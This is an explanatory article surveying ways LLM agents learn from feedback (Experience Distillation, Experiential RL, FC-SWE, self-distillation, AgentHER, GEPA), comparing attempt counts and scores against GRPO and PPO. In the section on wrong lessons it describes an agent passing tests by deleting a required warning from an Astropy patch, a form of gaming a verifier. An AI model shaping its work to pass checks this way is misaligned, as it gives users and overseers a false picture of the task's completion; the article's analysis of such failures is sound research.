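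The comparison between Self-Credit and GRPO doesn't hold computation equal. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 32-billion-parameter agent trained with Self-Credit took an average of 39.4 turns per question, three times as many as the agent trained with GRPO. A method that used summaries but no special credit assignment is a fairer comparison, since it took 40.8 turns. It scored 10 points lower than Self-Credit.

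The gains extend beyond ALFWorld and WebShop, but not for every method. GiGPO helped on AppWorld and on tool calls, but on GAIA it lowered the model's score from 23.4% to 13.3%. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO stopped after 6.7 turns on average and never opened a document known to help answer the question. Yin and colleagues ran these baselines themselves, and poorly chosen settings may partly explain the bad results. Still, GiGPO relies on comparing attempts in identical situations, which are less common on the open web than in a simulated house.

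None of these comparisons involves repairing software repositories. The closest evidence for that task comes from Hou and colleagues, whose PPO with a carefully pretrained critic had a small lead over GRPO. Jiang and colleagues found that PPO was more stable than GRPO on long tasks but improved more slowly while its critic was learning. To show that rewards for intermediate steps reduce the number of attempts, a study would have to count the attempts each method needs to reach the same score, including those used to train the critic or judge.

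GiGPO, HCAPO and Self-Credit all compare several attempts at the same task, which leaves a critic as the only one of the methods here that suits tasks that can't be restarted. Even if step rewards reduced the number of attempts 80-fold, the theoretical maximum for summed rewards, a SWE-Gym run that used 10,240 attempts would still need 128. If each attempt took a month and they ran one after another, that would take more than ten years.

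## Can an agent learn from more than its final score?

When an agent's program crashes on a hidden test, the testing software usually prints the type of error, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. Outcome training reduces all of this to a score of 0 and ignores what the agent could work out about its mistake by reading the text. In the moto task, one line of that text would have been more useful than many scores of 0. Methods that assign credit to individual steps divide the score more finely, but most still don't use the text.

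### Learning within the context window

The simplest way to use this text is to leave it in the agent's context and let the agent try again. Language models can adapt to what they read without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used it on 749 software tasks in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*. Their agent submitted a fix, read the verdict and continued from its edited code, for up to ten tries. In one task, from the web mapping application MapStore2, a button for removing a filter stopped working after the user opened and closed another panel. The agent's first five repairs failed and the sixth passed.

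Without a record of its earlier tries, the model solved an average of 5.3% of the tasks in a single attempt. When it could read that record and started again from the original code, it solved 76.4%. Gou and colleagues kept only records that ended in an accepted fix, so the model could read how it had solved the task before, and the improvement may not have come entirely from learning from failure.

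Memory also changes how an agent explores. In a small game that Gou and colleagues built, the player presses three coloured buttons, and only one of the 18 possible sequences earns a reward. An agent that remembers its failures and never repeats one needs at most 18 attempts. A model trained with GRPO kept choosing the same few sequences. When the winning sequence wasn't among them, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the model had learned nothing after eight updates.

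Seeing the details of a failed attempt doesn't help every agent, though. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model a second attempt at the SWE-bench Verified tasks it had failed. It solved 11.6% of them when it could see its failed patch and the test output, but 13.7% when it started afresh. After ordinary GRPO training, the model still did worse with this feedback (15.7%) than without it (18.6%). The harm may come from the failed patch. For a model that Liufu and colleagues had trained to use feedback, seeing only the test output raised the share of tasks solved from 17.0% to 20.4%, while seeing only the failed patch lowered it to 15.7%.

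An agent keeps what it learns this way only while the record stays in its context. It has to reread the record each time. The record averaged 82,400 tokens in Gou and colleagues' software tasks, and a long enough series of attempts fills the context window. Training can instead transfer the improvement to the model's weights.

### How Experience Distillation works

Experience Distillation, a method from Gou and colleagues, uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, keeps its original weights and can read the record of past attempts at a task. The other, the student, can't read the record and learns to act as the teacher would.

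The obvious option is to have the teacher attempt every task again and train the student on the results, which requires more attempts. A language model can simulate the environment instead, but its errors accumulate. In one run, a model simulating the text game Detective output that the player couldn't dance but then awarded ten points for dancing, and the teacher tried singing next.

Experience Distillation avoids both problems by asking the teacher for one action at a time and never carrying it out:

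1. Take a recorded attempt and stop at step t. Let h_t stand for everything the agent had seen and done by then.
2. Show the teacher h_t and a condensed record E of all the tries at that task, and ask for the next action, a′_t.
3. Train the student to choose a′_t when it sees only h_t.
4. Return to the recording, follow the action that the agent really took, and repeat at the next step.

The recording already shows how the environment responded to the agent's real action, so the procedure needs neither a new attempt nor a simulated environment. The loss that the student minimises is

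L(θ) = −Σ_t E[ log π_θ(a′_t | h_t) ], with a′_t drawn from π_θ₀( · | h_t, E).

Here E[ ] is an average over the teacher's possible answers, θ₀ is the teacher's weights and θ is the student's. A step adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if that probability is 0.9. The formula contains no reward, so the student learns about success only through the teacher, which has read how each try ended.

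A scene from Detective shows how this differs from imitation. The player stands outdoors, with a dead end to the east and the street to the west. If the agent went east in the recorded attempt, imitation would train the student to go east too, but a teacher that has read the record can choose west. Gou and colleagues' trained model chose west here and recalled that the player had died at a restaurant along the street in earlier attempts.

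Gou and colleagues put the teacher's answers for a whole attempt into a single training text, so the software didn't have to process the same long history for every step. This reduced the total time more than tenfold without lowering the scores. They also asked the teacher to reason at length before it answered. In a test on Detective, the student then kept 73% of the improvement it got from having the record in context, compared with 35% without that reasoning.

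| Method | 749 software tasks, solved in one attempt | Six text games, average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Untrained model with the record in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Direct imitation of the recorded attempts | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% (PPO) | 29.9 (GRPO) |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

The student kept 65% of the in-context improvement on the software tasks and 93% in the games. Direct imitation of the same records kept almost none of it. One likely reason is that the records contain a lot of rejected work. Another is that the final fix in a record builds on earlier tries that the student can't see when it starts from scratch.

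### What the comparison with reinforcement learning shows

On the software tasks, Experience Distillation used about 53 attempts per task, compared with 505 for PPO, a 9.6-fold reduction. In the games, it used about 8 attempts per game, compared with 448 for GRPO, a 57.2-fold reduction.

Gou and colleagues counted the attempts fairly on the software tasks. Their figure for distillation includes the attempts they discarded while looking for a usable record. PPO reached its best score at the end of its run, so counting the whole run makes sense. In the games, GRPO reached its best score after 240 attempts per game, and counting only those reduces the ratio from 57 to about 31. Neither ratio measures how many attempts the methods need to reach the same score, because distillation ended with a much higher score in both cases and PPO was still improving.

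The choice of tasks favours distillation. Each of the 749 tasks had a record in which the agent succeeded after at least one rejection, so learning in context had already worked on all of them. PPO had no such advantage, and it began at a pass rate of 5.3%, where an outcome provides at most 0.3 bits of information on average.

A more serious limitation is that the training and test tasks were the same. The student can't see the record during the test, but it has learned from a teacher that had read an accepted fix for the same bug. The model that remembers the deadly restaurant has likewise learned a fact about one game. Such knowledge is valuable if a task recurs, but programmers rarely need to fix the same bug twice. PPO training also used the test tasks, but a model learns much less about the solution from a pass or a fail than from a teacher that has read it.

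Gou and colleagues also tested the student on 494 software tasks held out of training. Its success rate in one attempt rose from 4.6% to 8.8%, a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 46.1 points on the practised tasks. The gain was about the same in unfamiliar repositories as in familiar ones, so the model had probably learned some general repair habits. But Gou and colleagues give no PPO score for these tasks, so their results don't show that distillation needs fewer attempts than PPO to teach skills that transfer. The audited SWE-Gym runs by Zhang and colleagues gained 5.4 points on new tasks with 10,240 attempts, while Gou and colleagues used about 39,000 attempts for their 4.2-point gain. This comparison is rough because the two models started from very different levels, but it gives no sign of a tenfold advantage for distillation.

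The method also uses additional computation in place of some attempts. The student kept 32% of the in-context improvement when the teacher wrote 0.17 times as many tokens as the records contained, and 65% when it wrote 2.79 times as many, or about 172 million. This may still be less computation than PPO used, since PPO's 378,000 attempts would have come to 3.8 billion tokens at only 10,000 tokens each. Gou and colleagues don't report the total computation for either method, and they describe the computation needed for the teacher's answers as a limitation.

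The savings would matter most for slow tasks. If one attempt took a month, a series of ten attempts would take ten months, while PPO's 375 updates would take more than 31 years. But Gou and colleagues ran eight to twelve series for each software task, so they needed several identical copies of the starting point. They also needed a verdict after every attempt. Repeated rounds of collecting and distilling may further reduce the number of attempts needed. In six games, the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 over five rounds, with 20 attempts per game in total.

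### Training the agent to use its failures

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) trains an agent to diagnose its own failures. After a poor first attempt, the agent reads the feedback, writes a reflection on what to change and tries again, guided by it. The reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt, so training favours reflections that lead to success. The agent also learns to imitate its successful second attempts without seeing the reflection.

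Shi and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, allowing each ten attempts per task. Their method split these into five first attempts and five second attempts. With it, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model earned an average reward of 0.87 in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, compared with 0.06 under GRPO. The model also earned 0.94 compared with 0.86 on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery lake, and 0.56 compared with 0.45 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches. A 7-billion-weight Olmo model gained much less in Sokoban, earning 0.20 compared with 0.04 under GRPO.

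The reflections explain only part of these gains. In one version, the Qwen model received the raw history of its first attempt and a general request to do better. It scored 0.59 in Sokoban, which means that much of the improvement there came from having a second attempt informed by the first. On FrozenLake, however, it scored only 0.60 with the same setup, well below GRPO. The researchers had hidden the rules of both puzzles, so the model could learn a great deal from a first attempt. An agent that already knows how its environment works may have less to gain.

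Liufu and colleagues apply a similar idea to software repair. After a failed patch, their system restores the repository and lets the agent try again, now with access to the old patch and the test output. Each attempt gets its own reward, so a later success doesn't reward the patch that failed. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model solved 41.7% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 38.9% after GRPO and 27.9% before training. With one retry, it solved 52.8%, compared with 48.5% for GRPO. These retries used feedback from the benchmark's own tests, which an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have.

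The second attempts also gave the model more practice, since each update used up to twice as many attempts as GRPO. When Liufu and colleagues ran the extra attempts without any information about the failure, the model solved 40.4% at the first attempt, so the extra practice accounts for about half of the 2.8-point lead over GRPO. Each version had only one training run, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. Training more clearly changed how the model used feedback. After training, it solved 19.0% of its failed tasks with feedback and 17.0% without, whereas the untrained model did better without feedback.

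### Rescoring the original answer

A model can also learn from feedback without a second attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let the model reread its own answer after seeing the feedback f. The model then recalculates the probability of each token y_t it wrote in reply to the question x, and the change becomes that token's advantage:

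A_t = log [ π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) ].

Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.5, but only 0.05 when its context also included the fact that the program had crashed. The token's advantage is log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3. A token whose probability stays the same has an advantage of zero. This method assigns credit much more precisely than GRPO, and it requires no critic.

On 131 competitive programming problems, the method scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 41.2%. As in Gou and colleagues' main experiment, the model trained on the same problems it was scored on, and half of the scoring tests were available during training. The lead was smaller, 70.2% to 66.6%, on science questions and tool calls with separate test problems. For these tasks, the feedback was a successful answer from the same group instead of an error message. All of the tasks required single answers, and Hübotter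 and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work.

A model can learn something from error messages even when every reward is zero. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems that the untrained model almost never solved and allowed 2,750 attempts at each. Their method found a solution in 53% of cases, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from the untrained model and 36% for keeping the feedback in the context window.

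Hübotter and colleagues also found that correcting the student's own answers worked better than training it to imitate the teacher's (48.8% against 42.7%). Gou and colleagues found the opposite in two text games, where imitating the teacher's actions kept 97% and 98% of the in-context improvement, while grading the student's own actions kept 9% and 0.4%. They suggest that the student rarely tried the decisive actions, so the teacher had nothing useful to grade. This could explain why the results differ, since a nearly correct program may need only a few changed tokens, but a player who never enters the right room learns little from corrections to its other moves.

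### Giving failed attempts a new goal

A failed attempt may be a good answer to a different request. Suppose a user asks for a supplier below a certain price, and the agent compares seven suppliers but the cheapest is just above the limit. With a slightly higher limit, the same work would have succeeded. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) turns such failures into training examples, using an idea first applied to simpler reinforcement-learning agents. One language model rewrites the request to match what the agent achieved, another checks the match, and the agent trains on the original attempt paired with the new request.

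Ding started with 500 successful and 3,000 failed attempts at web tasks. Relabelling the failures with new requests cost $2.98 and gave usable results for 2,144 of them. After training that included the relabelled failures, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 26.5% of 200 unseen tasks, compared with 17.8% after imitating only the successes. Across four models and two benchmarks, the gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

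The extra data alone doesn't explain this result, because training on the 3,000 failures with their original requests gave only 13.9%. Ding compared the method only with other ways of using recorded attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how it compares with reinforcement learning. The method probably suits searches and comparisons better than bug fixing, since few users would ask for the code that a failed repair produces.

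An agent can also learn more than one thing from a successful attempt. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second exercise to GRPO, training the model to predict the next several actions in each successful attempt. The agent still chooses one action at a time when it works. The added exercise improved overall results on five benchmarks, though not in the airline part of one customer-service test. It can't help with tasks that the agent never solves.

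### Revising the prompt instead of the weights

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves the agent's written instructions without changing its weights. The program maintains a pool of prompts. It picks one that does best on at least some tasks, tries it on a small batch, and shows a language model the attempts, the scores and any error messages. The language model proposes a revised prompt, which enters the pool if it scores higher on the same batch. Keeping prompts that are good at different tasks prevents the program from settling too early on one approach.

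The resulting instructions can be quite specific. In one question-answering system, the revised prompt included an instruction to search for the wider region next if the question is about that region but the first search finds the population of a small parish.

Across six tasks, including mathematics and question answering, a model with 8 billion weights scored 6% higher on average with revised prompts than after GRPO with 24,000 attempts. Revising prompts also works with models whose weights the user can't change. But the model has to read the longer prompt every time it is used, and a prompt can only bring out abilities the model already has. The six tasks were much shorter than repairing a repository, so the result may not hold for long agent tasks.

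| Study | What it reuses | Number of attempts | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues | Records of repeated tries | 9.6 times fewer than PPO, 57.2 times fewer than GRPO | Teacher's answers at every recorded step |
| Shi and colleagues | Feedback and the agent's reflections | Same as GRPO | Reflections and an imitation step |
| Liufu and colleagues | Failed patches and test output | Up to twice as many per update as GRPO | The second attempts |
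| Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages and successful answers | A quarter of GRPO's for the same score | Rescoring each answer |
| Ding | Failed attempts | No new ones | About four model calls per failed attempt |
| Yu and colleagues | Action sequences from successes | Down to half of GRPO's | 11% more time per update for the predictions |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Whole attempts with feedback | Down to 1/35 of GRPO's | A longer prompt at every use |

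The ratios come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The ratios for Gou and colleagues also compare different final scores. The last two are the best cases the researchers report.

### When the lesson is wrong

An agent can learn a verifier's mistakes faster from text feedback than from a score. With a score alone, training in the pandas task could reinforce the exact wording of the developers' warning only after the agent had produced it by chance. If the test output printed the required warning, the agent could learn it after one failure.

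An example from Liufu and colleagues shows how this can happen. An issue in the astronomy library Astropy discussed changing how tables handle certain arrays, with a warning to users before the change. The agent's first patch made the change and included a warning, but it failed two tests. After reading the test output, the agent removed the warning, and the patch passed. Liufu and colleagues note that passing doesn't prove the patch did what the issue proposed. They haven't yet tested how their method responds to misleading feedback.

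The agent's own diagnosis can be wrong too. Shi and colleagues' system stores reflections that led to success and shows them to the agent in later tasks. In Sokoban, the Olmo model scored 0.24 without this memory and 0.20 with it. The researchers suspect that the agent kept using inaccurate early reflections, although the difference in scores is small.

These methods differ in how soon they would reveal a bad lesson. Shi and colleagues reward a reflection only if the next attempt goes well, and Agrawal and colleagues test every new prompt before keeping it. Experience Distillation doesn't carry out the teacher's actions, so if the teacher misreads the record, the student learns a mistake that shows up only when the student next attempts a task.

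Mistakes can also reinforce themselves when the teacher changes along with the student. Hübotter and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 36.1% when the teacher always used the student's latest weights, and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.6% with one that could change only slightly.

Even accurate, informative feedback may not help training. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied the same kind of self-distillation to KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors. A 120-billion-parameter model scored 26.3% when its teacher received the results of running the code and 30.4% when the teacher received only the prompt. The scores with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6% across three runs, so this is only weak evidence that feedback did harm.

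Checking the lessons first can reduce the harm from wrong ones. In Ding's experiment, removing the confidence check raised the share of wrong labels from 2.9% to 15.0% and lowered the success rate from 26.5% to 22.3%, which was still better than imitating the successes alone. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, describes GATES, which samples several answers from the teacher and learns from what they agree on. This filters out occasional errors but not a misunderstanding that all the answers share. With prompt revision, a person can read the instructions and delete a false rule, while a false lesson in the weights is much harder to find.
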